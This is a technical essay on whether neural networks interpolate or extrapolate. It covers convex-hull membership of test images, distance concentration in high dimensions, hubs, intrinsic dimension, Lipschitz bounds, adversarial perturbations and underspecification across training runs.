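For real data, Balestriero and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. No whole test image would have fallen inside the hull, so they reduced the images and measured how the share of test images inside the hull changed as they restored detail. In one version they kept a patch of pixels from the centre and enlarged it, and in the other they blurred the whole image and sampled it more and more finely. Both versions stopped at 147 numbers per image, which is 19% of an MNIST image, 5% of a CIFAR image and less than 1% of an ImageNet image.

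In all three datasets, the share of test images inside the hull fell roughly exponentially and became negligible long before the full images were used. The share can't be higher for full images. If a weighted average of the training images exactly reproduces a test image, the same weights also reproduce any patch or blurred copy of it from the corresponding patches or blurred copies of the training images. An image outside the hull when reduced to 147 numbers in this way must therefore also be outside it when all its pixels are used.

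The share fell at different rates, which the researchers attribute to differences in affine dimension. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to count the directions needed to account for 90% to 99% of the variation. For images cut to the same size, MNIST needed the most directions and ImageNet the fewest. This explanation is sensible, but the count isn't the affine dimension itself, and the remaining 1% of variation is enough to push a point out of the hull. According to *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, the hull of CIFAR-10 has the full 3,072 dimensions.

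### Test images in embedding space

A network turns an image's pixels into an embedding before classifying it, and new images may fall between old ones in that embedding. To test this, Balestriero and colleagues used ResNet-18, a common image network whose final embedding has 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random and computed the share of test images inside the hull of the training images. They did this for a network trained on ImageNet and for one with random starting weights. For comparison, they also multiplied the pixels by random numbers, without a network.

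| Data | Representation | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | random projection | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| MNIST | untrained ResNet-18 | 94% | 21% | 0% |
| MNIST | trained ResNet-18 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | random projection | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| CIFAR | untrained ResNet-18 | 88% | 23% | 0% |
| CIFAR | trained ResNet-18 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | random projection | 81% | 48% | 22% |
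| ImageNet | untrained ResNet-18 | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| ImageNet | trained ResNet-18 | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The number of dimensions matters far more than anything else in the table. With 10 dimensions, at least 80% of test images are inside the hull, and with 30 most are outside, whatever the data and the representation. Some of the averages have a wide spread (the MNIST figure is 14%, plus or minus 12 points). The share of images inside the hull can only be lower with all 512 dimensions than with 30 of them, for the same reason as with patches of pixels.

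Training the network makes surprisingly little difference to how many test images fall inside the hull. For CIFAR and ImageNet, the figures for trained and untrained networks are within a few points of each other, although training is what makes the embeddings useful for recognising objects. If hull membership explained good generalisation, we would expect a large gap. MNIST is an exception, with more test images inside the hull after training, but the network was trained on photographs, not digits.

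People usually look at embeddings in two-dimensional plots, which can make new points appear to fall among old ones even when they are outside the hull in the original space. Balestriero and colleagues showed this by using eight popular methods to flatten the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner is outside the hull of the others, but in every plot many corners appeared to be surrounded by their neighbours.

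Methods that preserve distances don't avoid the problem either. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that a linear map can take N points into d dimensions and keep every pairwise distance within a factor of 1 ± ε, provided that

d ≥ 24/(3ε² − 2ε³) × ln N.

Interpolation is likely in the original D dimensions only if N grows exponentially with D, which makes ln N proportional to D. The lemma then requires more than D dimensions, so it gives no reduction. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and a distortion of 10%, it requires about 9,300 dimensions, three times as many as the images have. So when the lemma does allow a dataset to be compressed, new samples were almost certainly outside the hull before compression.

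### How far outside?

A test image outside the hull could still be very close to it. Roozbeh Yousefzadeh measured the distance in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*. King and Zeng's linear programme only establishes whether suitable weights exist, whereas Yousefzadeh searched for the permissible weights that bring the weighted average of the training images as close as possible to the test image. This gives both the nearest point of the hull and the distance to it. The nearest point usually mixes only a few training images, 26 in one of his examples.

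Every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 was outside the convex hull of the training set. For CIFAR-10, the average distance to the hull was only 10% of the hull's diameter, but that percentage is small partly because the diameter is so large. It is 13,621 when pixel values run from 0 to 255, and no two images of this size can be more than 14,134 apart, so it must be the distance between two nearly opposite images. Two training images are 4,838 apart on average. The average test image's distance from the hull is 28% of that, and the largest distance, about 3,500, is 72%.

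The images stayed outside the hull after Yousefzadeh replaced pixels with wavelet coefficients, which describe an image by its patterns at different scales, even when he kept only a small subset of the coefficients. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, he found all the test images outside the hull both in a late layer with 4,096 dimensions and after the network had reduced them to 64 dimensions. However, Bonnasse-Gahot found most test samples inside the hull in the last hidden layer of the networks he studied.

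In *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, Yousefzadeh and Jessica Mollick argue against the view that high dimension pushes every point only a negligible distance outside the hull, leaving the network interpolating for practical purposes. They point out that the gap remains considerable even in the 64-dimensional layer, with 50,000 training samples. They also argue that an image has to change visibly to reach the hull, and that the changes affect the object in the picture. When they moved every CIFAR-10 test image to its nearest point on the hull, a trained network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%.

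That drop is good evidence that the distances aren't negligible to the network. It is also a problem for the hull test. A point on the hull's surface belongs to the hull, so all the altered images count as interpolation, yet the network gets two thirds of them wrong. It gets more than nine in ten of the originals right, even though they are all extrapolations. The altered images are blurry mixtures that people also struggle to recognise, so this isn't a fair comparison of ordinary photographs inside and outside the hull. It still clearly shows that predictions inside the hull can be unreliable.

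The gap is modest compared with the far larger gaps Yousefzadeh found when he shuffled the pixel values or replaced the images with random points. He says shuffling increased the distance by orders of magnitude, which can't be true of the average image, because a hundredfold increase would put it well outside the range of possible pixel values. But real test images are clearly closer to the training images than chance would predict, as expected of photographs of the same ten kinds of object.

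Tabular data can look different. Yousefzadeh and Mollick found that 54% of the test samples in a credit dataset from the company FICO lay outside the hull, by an average of 1.5% of its diameter. They note that deep networks clearly outperform simple models on CIFAR-10 but not on this dataset, and suggest that the amount of extrapolation explains the difference. Two datasets are too few to support this, particularly when one consists of photographs and the other of financial records. The FICO figures do show that the hull test can still divide inputs into two sizeable groups when the data have few enough dimensions.

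### A test with one answer

For images, it makes no such division. Suppose a network classifies 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly and all 10,000 are outside the hull. The test flags the 9,500 correct predictions along with the 500 mistakes, and someone who learns that a new image is outside still has only the 5% error rate to go on. The same would be true if every image were inside. (Text needs its own treatment, since the average of two sequences of words has no obvious meaning.)

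Balestriero and colleagues conclude that extrapolation is not necessarily something to avoid, because networks that perform extremely well do it all the time. Their results support this, but they recorded only where test images lie. They did not compare the network's accuracy on near and distant images, so their experiments don't show whether errors become more frequent with distance. They call for better geometric definitions of interpolation and extrapolation that correspond to generalisation.

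The CIFAR-10 test images lie at very different distances from the hull, so a definition based on distance could distinguish between them. Distance to the hull can also carry information about an image. Yousefzadeh and Mollick found that distance to the hull of the MNIST training set separates most MNIST test images from CIFAR-10 photographs, so it could be used to detect inputs that don't belong to the task. Yousefzadeh also cites earlier work with Furong Huang in which they reduced MNIST images to 100 wavelet coefficients and measured the distance from each test image to a separate hull for each digit. Those distances predicted the right digit for more than 98.5% of the test images.

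Neither result shows that distance can predict which photographs a CIFAR-10 network will misclassify. Telling digits from photographs is much easier than telling a hard photograph of a cat from an easy one, and distance in pixel space depends on properties, such as brightness, that have little to do with difficulty. The CIFAR-10 test images farthest from the hull are mostly very white or very black, because those are the extremes of the pixel scale.

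## Why distances and diameters stop discriminating as features multiply

Even when every new input is outside the hull, some may be much farther from the training data than others. Distance can help predict errors only if it varies enough to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. But when data have many independent features, nearly all distances are about the same.

### Distances between random points

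If two points each have d features, all drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, their difference in one feature has a variance of 2. The square of that difference has a mean of 2 and a variance of 8. The squared distance between the points is the sum of d such squares, so it has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives a relative spread of √(2/d).

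| Features (d) | Typical distance, √(2d) | Relative spread of the squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 44.7 | 4.5% |
| 150,528 (an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels) | 549 | 0.4% |

The typical distance grows with the number of features, but its standard deviation stays close to 1. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between Gaussian points in 300 dimensions. None is below 20 and most are around 25, as expected from √600 = 24.5. With 150,528 features and a million training points, a new input would be about 544 from the nearest training point and 553 from the farthest, a difference of less than 2%.

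A predictor of errors also has to distinguish one new input from another. Moving an input by one unit changes its nearest-neighbour distance by at most one unit. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) uses this fact to prove that, under its assumptions, nearly all new inputs in high dimension have almost the same nearest-neighbour distance, which approaches the average distance between two points. The effect is already noticeable in 50 dimensions. For 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube, the median nearest-neighbour distance is 1.97, and the average distance between two points is 2.87.

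### The theorem and its condition

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general result about a new input and n data points. Let D be the distance from the input to a randomly chosen data point, and let DMIN and DMAX be its distances to the nearest and farthest ones. The condition is that, for some fixed power p > 0,

variance of Dᵖ / (mean of Dᵖ)² → 0 as the dimension grows.

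Suppose that, as the number of features d grows, the variance of the p-th power of the distance from a query to a random data point, divided by the square of its mean, goes to 0. Let DMAX and DMIN be the largest and smallest distances from the query to the data points. Then for every ε > 0, the probability that DMAX ≤ (1 + ε) × DMIN approaches 1. For Gaussian points and p = 2, the ratio of variance to squared mean is 2/d, so the condition holds.

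The condition makes Dᵖ, divided by its mean, almost certain to be close to 1. Because n is fixed, this is true of all n distances at once, including the smallest and the largest, so their ratio approaches 1. Durrant and Kabán proved a converse, which *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues, 2025) restates. If the condition fails and the dataset is large enough, the nearest and farthest points remain distinguishable.

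Beyer and colleagues ran simulations with a million points to find out how many dimensions are too many, which the limit doesn't specify. With one uniformly distributed feature, the farthest point was on the order of 10⁷ times as far away as the nearest. With ten independent features, this ratio was six orders of magnitude smaller, and with 20 it was only four.

The number of features matters less than how much new variation each one adds. Suppose a dataset's 1,000 features are ten independent Gaussian values, each copied 100 times. Every squared distance is then 100 times what it would be with ten features, so the relative spread is still 45%. In one simulation by Beyer and colleagues, all the points lay on a plane, and the contrast stayed at its two-dimensional level however many features they added. In another, each feature was half the previous one plus a new random value. All those features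 were correlated, yet contrast fell almost as fast as with independent ones. The theorem can therefore hold without strict independence, provided that variation is spread over more and more directions.

### Hubs

Distance concentration also affects which training points become nearest neighbours. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, listed the five nearest neighbours of every point in a dataset and counted how many lists each point was on. The average is always five. In three dimensions most points are near that average, but in high dimensions a few points, called hubs, are on very many lists and many points are on none. For 10,000 Gaussian points, the skewness of the counts (a measure of lopsidedness that is 0 for a symmetric distribution) was 0.1 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

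Hubs, the points that appear on many nearest-neighbour lists, form near the centre of the data. The squared distance from a fixed point a to a random standard Gaussian point in d dimensions has a mean of |a|² + d, so a point closer to the centre is closer to the other points on average. In high dimensions, the other differences between distances are so small that this advantage often determines which point is nearest. By a rough calculation for 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, a point at the typical distance from the centre appears on fewer than two lists, while a point two standard deviations closer appears on about 40. In simulations by Radovanović and colleagues, the rank correlation between the number of lists a point appears on and its distance from the centre went from −0.05 in 3 dimensions to −0.87 in 100.

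Hubs also occur in real data. *GICDM* (2026) reports them in the embeddings of several widely used image networks. The least affected case is ImageNet photographs embedded by the DINOv2 network. Even there, the most popular 1% of images are on more than four times as many lists as the average image, and 10% are on none.

The nearest training example may therefore be a hub with no particular resemblance to the new input. The nearest-neighbour distance also depends on the new input's position, since it is smaller for an input near the centre whether or not the training data contain anything like that input.

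### The diameter as a yardstick

Dividing a distance by the diameter of the training data seems to solve the problem of scale. It has some justification, because every point in the training data's convex hull is within one diameter of every training point. If x is the weighted average λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ, its distance from a training point xⱼ is at most the same weighted average of the distances from x₁, …, xₙ to xⱼ, and none of those distances exceeds the diameter.

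The converse is false, because a point can be within one diameter of every run and still lie outside the hull. The chemist's four runs have a diameter of 1.41. A setting of 210 degrees and 1.5 atmospheres, the point (2.1, 1.5), is at most 1.21 from every run, but it is outside the hull because no run was hotter than 200 degrees.

Almost any new input from the same population passes this test, whatever the dimension. To be more than a diameter from some training point, the new input has to be one of the two points farthest apart in the enlarged dataset. All n + 1 points are equally likely to be in that pair, so the chance is 2/(n + 1), or about 1 in 25,000 for a training set of 50,000 images.

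The diameter also depends on just two points, so a single outlier can determine it. If the chemist mistypes a fifth run as 1,000 degrees and 1 atmosphere, the diameter rises from 1.41 to 9.06. Setting B is still 0.50 from its nearest run, but that distance falls from 35% of the diameter to under 6%. The two nearly opposite images that set CIFAR-10's diameter lower Yousefzadeh's percentages in the same way. The range in each term of the Gower distance is also sensitive to single outliers.

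Dividing by the diameter doesn't remove the effect of units either. Consider a setting C at 200 degrees and 2.6 atmospheres. With temperature in hundreds of degrees, C is 0.60 from its nearest run and B is 0.50 from its own, so B is closer to the data. With temperature in tens of degrees, C is still 0.60 away but B is 5.0 away, so C is closer. B's distance rises from 35% to 50% of the diameter, while C's falls from 42% to 6%. Rescaling one feature reverses the ranking, and dividing both distances by the same diameter doesn't change their order.

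Many systems rescale every vector to length 1 before comparing them, which limits the diameter to 2. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. According to *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026), independent random directions are 90 degrees apart on average, with a variance that shrinks in proportion to 1/d. Unrelated vectors are therefore about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, only 71% of the maximum diameter, and in 1,000 dimensions the standard deviation of this distance is just 0.02.

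### Data that keep their contrast

Real features are rarely independent, and nearest-neighbour methods work on many datasets with hundreds of features. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) points out that nearest-neighbour classifiers remain reasonably accurate in high dimension, although the concentration of distances would seem to make their predictions random.

Distances can still separate clusters in high dimensions. Suppose the data form two Gaussian clusters in 1,000 dimensions, with unit variance in each dimension and centres 60 apart. Two points in the same cluster are nearly always about 44.7 apart, and two points in different clusters about 74.8. If the clusters correspond to classes, a classifier only needs a neighbour from the right cluster. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that nearest-neighbour queries are meaningful in this case, provided the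 new input really belongs to one of the clusters. But distances within a cluster are still nearly equal, so they give little help in finding the points that a model gets wrong.

*On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (He, Kumar and Chang, 2012) measures contrast as the average distance from a new input to the data divided by the distance to its nearest neighbour. For four collections of 95,000 numerical descriptions of images, this ratio ranged from 1.66 to 4.81. The lowest ratio was for descriptions with 10,000 features, though the paper's formula gives about 1.03 for that many independent, uniformly distributed features. The highest was for colour histograms with 1,382 features, where only 22 directions accounted for 85% of the variance.

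Distances between raw images also vary more than they would if the pixels were independent. If every pixel value in CIFAR-10 were an independent draw between 0 and 255, two training images would be about 5,770 apart on average, and no two of the 50,000 would be likely to be more than 6,200 apart. For the real images, Yousefzadeh reports an average distance of 4,838 and a maximum of 13,621. Some of this extra variation probably comes from overall brightness, which changes all the pixels together.

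Hubs are also weaker in real data than the number of features would suggest. Across 50 real datasets, Radovanović and colleagues found that the skewness of the neighbour counts had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of features and 0.80 with estimated intrinsic dimension. They also shuffled the values within each feature, which keeps each feature's distribution but removes the relationships between features. In a dataset of spoken letters with 617 features, shuffling raised the skewness from 1.1 to 6.5.

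Low contrast also doesn't prove that a distance is uninformative. With a million independent Gaussian features, random points are about 1,414 apart, with a standard deviation of about 1. A training point at a distance of 1,400 is only 1% closer than average, but practically no unrelated point would be that close by chance. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) analyses noisy data in which relative contrast falls to zero as features are added, and shows that in some cases a point still very probably has the correct nearest neighbour. Whether distances are informative depends on how large the gaps between them are compared with their random variation, which a percentage of the diameter doesn't measure.

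### How many dimensions do images have?

If images vary in only a few ways, distances between them should keep much of their contrast. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of common image datasets from how quickly neighbours accumulate around each image. In m dimensions the number of points within a radius r grows like rᵐ, so doubling the radius takes in four times as many points on a flat sheet and eight times as many in a solid block. If Tⱼ is the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that image is

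m = 1 / (average of ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) over j = 1, …, k − 1).

For example, neighbours at distances of 10, 10.5 and 11 give an intrinsic dimension estimate of about 14. The estimate rises as the distances become more similar. Pope and colleagues combined the estimates from individual images, using between 3 and 20 neighbours.

| Dataset | Numbers per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 to 13 |
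| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 to 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 to 43 |

They also trained networks to tell apart two dog breeds in artificial images generated with a controlled number of free variables. With more free variables, the networks needed more training examples to reach the same test error, while resizing the images made little difference. This supports the view that intrinsic dimension affects how hard a whole dataset is to learn, but it doesn't identify which images a network will get wrong.

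These estimates are uncertain. For CIFAR-10, the other methods that Pope and colleagues tried gave estimates from 7 to 96. Their own method levelled off on artificial images, giving about 30 both for images with 64 free variables and for images with 128. The number of free variables is only an upper limit on the true dimension, but the test suggests that the ImageNet figures could be too low. Huang and colleagues note that methods based on distances tend to underestimate high dimensions. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), which uses an image-generating model to estimate the dimension, gives about 97 for MNIST, and 30 when the digits are shrunk to 12 × 12 pixels. For images of the digit 1 alone, the methods compared in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) give estimates from 8 to 85, although researchers generally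 expect 8 to 11.

All these estimates are far below the number of pixels, and fewer dimensions mean much more contrast between distances. Squared distances have a relative spread of 22% for Gaussian data with 43 independent features, compared with 0.4% for 150,528 features. But even at 20 dimensions, the farthest of a million random points was only four times as far away as the nearest.

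## Why a network's errors do not follow input distance

Suppose a new input is clearly nearer to one training example than to all the others, and the network was right on that example. Whether it is also right on the new input depends on how fast its output and the true answer change between the two points. King and Zeng's inequality assumes that both change slowly, but a deep network's output can change quickly, and with images the true answer often does too.

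### A guarantee that shrinks with every layer

For a network f with Lipschitz constant L, a training point z and a new input x, the definition of the constant gives

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L × |x − z|.

A standard layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of that matrix, which is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. Between such layers, most networks apply a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so never moves two inputs farther apart. The difference between two inputs can grow by at most the first layer's norm, then by at most the second's, and so on. This gives the bound that *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states for a network of k layers:

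L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₖ‖.

With ten layers of norm 3, the bound is 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Suppose this network outputs one score, positive for cats and negative for dogs, and gives a training photograph of a cat a score of 10. The inequality guarantees that the answer stays "cat" within a distance of 10/59,049, or about 0.00017. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, changing one pixel by a single step moves the photograph by 0.0039, so the guarantee covers no image other than the training photograph itself.

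The product can be far too pessimistic, because it assumes that every layer stretches most in the direction that the layer before it stretched most. If one layer triples the first coordinate and divides the second by three, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a norm of 3 and the bound is 9, but together they stretch nothing. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the product arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but states that it can be "overly conservative". *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks. The same paper obtains an upper bound of 36 million for AlexNet, an early image network, and states that the true value is probably much lower.

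### How steep are real networks?

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed upper and lower bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant. The upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. The lower bound is the network's steepest slope at any training example they checked. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, trained on ImageNet, the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart.

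The true value is probably much closer to the lower number. Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images where a smaller ResNet was steepest and mixed them with one another to look for steeper places. The slopes rose by less than a factor of two. They also trained a small network on 45 points from three overlapping classes in a plane, where they could search the whole area. The steepest slope was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 among a million points spread over the area, while the product bound was 389.1.

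The classical argument gives no guarantee when it uses the extremely large bounds that people can compute, though those bounds don't show that the networks themselves are that steep. The smaller estimates don't restore the guarantee either, because a slope of 144 is very steep when the centres of the classes are only 2.6 apart.

The location of the steep regions is a bigger problem for distance tests than their size. In the plane, the network changed fastest at the boundary between classes, which ran close to the training points. When Khromov and Singh doubled the width of the area they searched, they found nothing steeper. The network's answer could therefore be more likely to change suddenly right beside a training example than far from all of them.

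Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have no product bound in their standard form, because the Lipschitz constant of a standard attention layer is infinite when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the architecture and constrained the weights throughout training to keep the bound finite. With a bound below 10, a transformer with 145 million parameters correctly predicted 21% of the next tokens (words or pieces of words) in internet text. An unconstrained transformer predicted 39.4% correctly, and the constrained one needed a bound of 10²⁶⁴ to match it.

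That bound is also very loose. On one large batch of text, the largest value inside the constrained network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained one, which suggests that the constrained network operates far from its worst case. Still, no network in this experiment had both competitive accuracy and a useful guarantee.

### Three changes to a handwritten digit

Even a network with a small Lipschitz constant would have trouble with pixel distance, because it is a poor guide to whether two images show the same thing. For example, a 28 × 28 image might show the digit 1 as a white stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels high, with black as 0 and white as 1.

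Shifting the stroke one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels from white to black and 20 from black to white. The new image is still a 1, but its distance from the original is √40, or about 6.3. Shifting the stroke by ten pixels gives the same distance, since the old and new strokes don't overlap in either case.

Now change every pixel by 0.1 instead. The image moves by √(784 × 0.01) = 2.8, less than half as far, and a person still reads a 1. Yet a change of this size can flip the answer of a network that has no special protection, if someone chooses carefully which pixels to lighten and which to darken. (A black pixel can only get lighter and a white one only darker, so a real change of this kind on this image would be somewhat smaller.)

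Finally, adding a horizontal bar eight pixels long to the top of the stroke also moves the image by √8, or about 2.8, and turns it into a 7.

The change with the largest of the three distances should not affect the answer. The other two changes have equal distances, but only one of them alters the right answer. No threshold on pixel distance could therefore separate the changes that matter from those that don't.

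An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. Such inputs exist partly because many tiny changes can add up. For example, a model might multiply each of an image's 784 pixels by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and add up the results. If every pixel changes by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.28. If every change pushes the total the same way, it moves by 7.84, which is 28 times as much, although both altered images are 2.8 from the original. The effect of a change therefore depends on its direction as well as its distance from the original.

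Sensitivity to such changes also differs between networks trained on the same data. Newhouse and colleagues compared two simple networks that both classified 45% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. One had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the adversarial changes grew larger.

Making a network less sensitive doesn't solve the problem, because the true answer can also change over a short distance, as it did when the 1 became a 7. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tested MNIST models trained to give the same answer for all images within a set distance of a digit, in some cases with a mathematical proof that they do. Within that distance, the researchers produced images that people read as a different digit, and the models got them wrong because they kept their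 old answer, as they had been trained to do.

### Changes that a network ignores

A function is invariant to a change in its input if the change leaves its output the same. Image networks can be nearly invariant to small shifts, so the first of the three changes usually does no harm despite its size. This near-invariance comes partly from the architecture. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so if the stroke moves one pixel to the right, the layer's response to it moves too. Later layers often pool the responses, for example by keeping only the largest in each neighbourhood, which discards much of the information about exact position.

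Developers can also teach invariance through data augmentation, which means training on shifted, flipped or recoloured copies of each image with the original label. If the distance calculation includes those copies as training data, a shifted 1 has a close neighbour. But there are no such copies to include when the invariance comes from the architecture.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, suggest that learning the right invariances effectively widens the range of a model's training data, because the model then ignores some of the variation in new inputs. A useful distance measure would have to ignore the same variation, and identifying that variation requires examining the model.

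### Far from the data

Small distances in pixel space can mislead, but one might still expect large ones to mean large errors. Xu and colleagues examined what networks do outside the region that supplies their training examples. (If that region is a box and the examples are plentiful, this is nearly the same as outside the hull.)

A ReLU network is made of linear pieces. Each unit is either at zero or passes its input through, and as long as no unit switches, the output changes at a constant rate. The number of pieces is finite, so the output must eventually follow a straight line along any ray from the origin. Xu and colleagues proved something more useful for a two-layer network in an idealised setting, in which the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Along a direction v, for any step h > 0,

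f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β × h as t grows,

where the slope β depends on the training data and the direction. The gap between the actual slope and β shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line fitted the predictions outside the training range almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit), and the predictions often straightened close to the data.

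Whether the straight line is right depends on the task. Suppose a network has learned y = x² perfectly between −1 and 1 and continues with a slope of 2 beyond x = 1. At x = 2 it predicts 3 instead of 4, and at x = 11 it predicts 21 instead of 121. The error grows with distance, as we would expect from the classical argument. But if the true relationship beyond 1 is a line with the same slope, the network is right at both points. The inputs and their distances are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from distance which case we are in.

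Xu and colleagues also give conditions under which the idealised network converges to the true function everywhere, however far from the training data, as the number of examples grows. The true function must be linear, and the training region must contain a connected set of points that covers every direction from the origin. In their experiments, the error was small under these conditions but much larger when they restricted some features to one sign or held one feature constant.

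This condition depends on the directions the data cover from the origin rather than on distances. Suppose the chemist now samples settings throughout the square between 100 and 200 degrees and 1 and 2 atmospheres. From the origin, those settings cover only a narrow range of directions. If the chemist subtracts the average temperature and pressure from every setting, the origin moves to the middle of the square and the data cover all directions. This leaves the distance between any two settings unchanged, but only the shifted data meet the condition.

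The activation function, the simple function applied between layers, also affects how a network extrapolates. When Xu and colleagues replaced ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function, the networks did well outside the training range only when the target was itself a tanh function and the range was wide enough. With squaring as the activation, two-layer networks extrapolated a quadratic function correctly, but four-layer networks did not.

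Their most practical example is a network that finds shortest paths through a graph, a set of points joined by weighted edges. A classic algorithm repeatedly updates each point's distance from the start to

the minimum, over its neighbours, of (the neighbour's distance + the weight of the edge between them).

If the architecture already takes the minimum, the trained parts only have to learn addition, which is linear. Such networks did well on graphs with unseen sizes, structures and edge weights. Networks that summed over the neighbours did not, because their trained parts had to learn the minimum, which isn't linear. The choice of design mattered much less within the training range.

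*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often drift towards a constant, rather than continuing in a straight line, as inputs move away from the training distribution. This constant tends to be close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For ten equally common classes, that would be a probability of 10% for each. Error would then level off with distance instead of growing without limit. Which pattern occurs depends on the network and the task.

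### The same data, different answers

Networks can disagree even when they share the same architecture, training data and settings, because training starts from random weights and processes the examples in a random order. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other inputs.

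A simple example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine this difference but not β or D. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 give growth of 0.2 per day. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infectious in the first case and 4.5% in the second, by the model's standard formula. Two forecasters could therefore fit the same equations to the same observations equally well and still give a hospital very different advice about the same future date.

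D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. The networks had nearly identical accuracy on the standard test images, at 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. They then tested the networks on versions of the images with severe artificial corruptions, and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

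| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Brightened | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

On pixelated images, the spread in accuracy between networks was about 20 times as large as on the standard ones. A network one standard deviation above the average got 22.1% right, and one the same amount below got 17.3%. Accuracy on the standard test showed no reliable correlation with accuracy on the corrupted images. A distance that does not depend on the network is the same for all of them, so it cannot explain this spread.

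The averages don't fit pixel distance well either. Pixelation caused far more errors than brightening, though it probably moves a photograph less. D'Amour and colleagues didn't measure these distances, but adding 0.3 to each of a photograph's 150,528 values moves it a Euclidean distance of 116. Replacing each block of pixels with its average moves it only 39 if pixels typically differ from that average by 0.1.

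One of their results does support distance as a predictor of errors. Two of the networks disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet photographs and 25% of ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. If the ObjectNet images are farther from the training data in some relevant sense, this is the model dependence King and Zeng warned about. At least one network is wrong whenever two disagree, so a large distance could be a reason to expect more errors across the collection as a whole.

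Larger models and more data reduced the errors, but networks with similar accuracy on the standard test still differed more on altered images. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with 30 copies of a bigger network that had first trained on 300 million images. The copies averaged 86.2% on ImageNet, again with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, but the standard deviation on images with altered contrast was 1.9 points. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in medical images, varying only the random starting point of the last stage. The networks' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set, though this comparison used only 287 images from the new camera.

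### Different answers from one training run

A network can change its behaviour on the same inputs during training, even when the training data hardly change. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows OLMo 3 32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, through training. The model's developers released its training data and many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

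One test gives the model a few correctly solved sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, then asks it for 68 − 60. A model that does the subtraction answers 8, while one that continues the sequence answers 4. After 2.17 trillion tokens of training, OLMo 3 32B got 81% of such questions right. At 2.19 trillion it got 0%, and at 2.21 trillion it got 81.7%.

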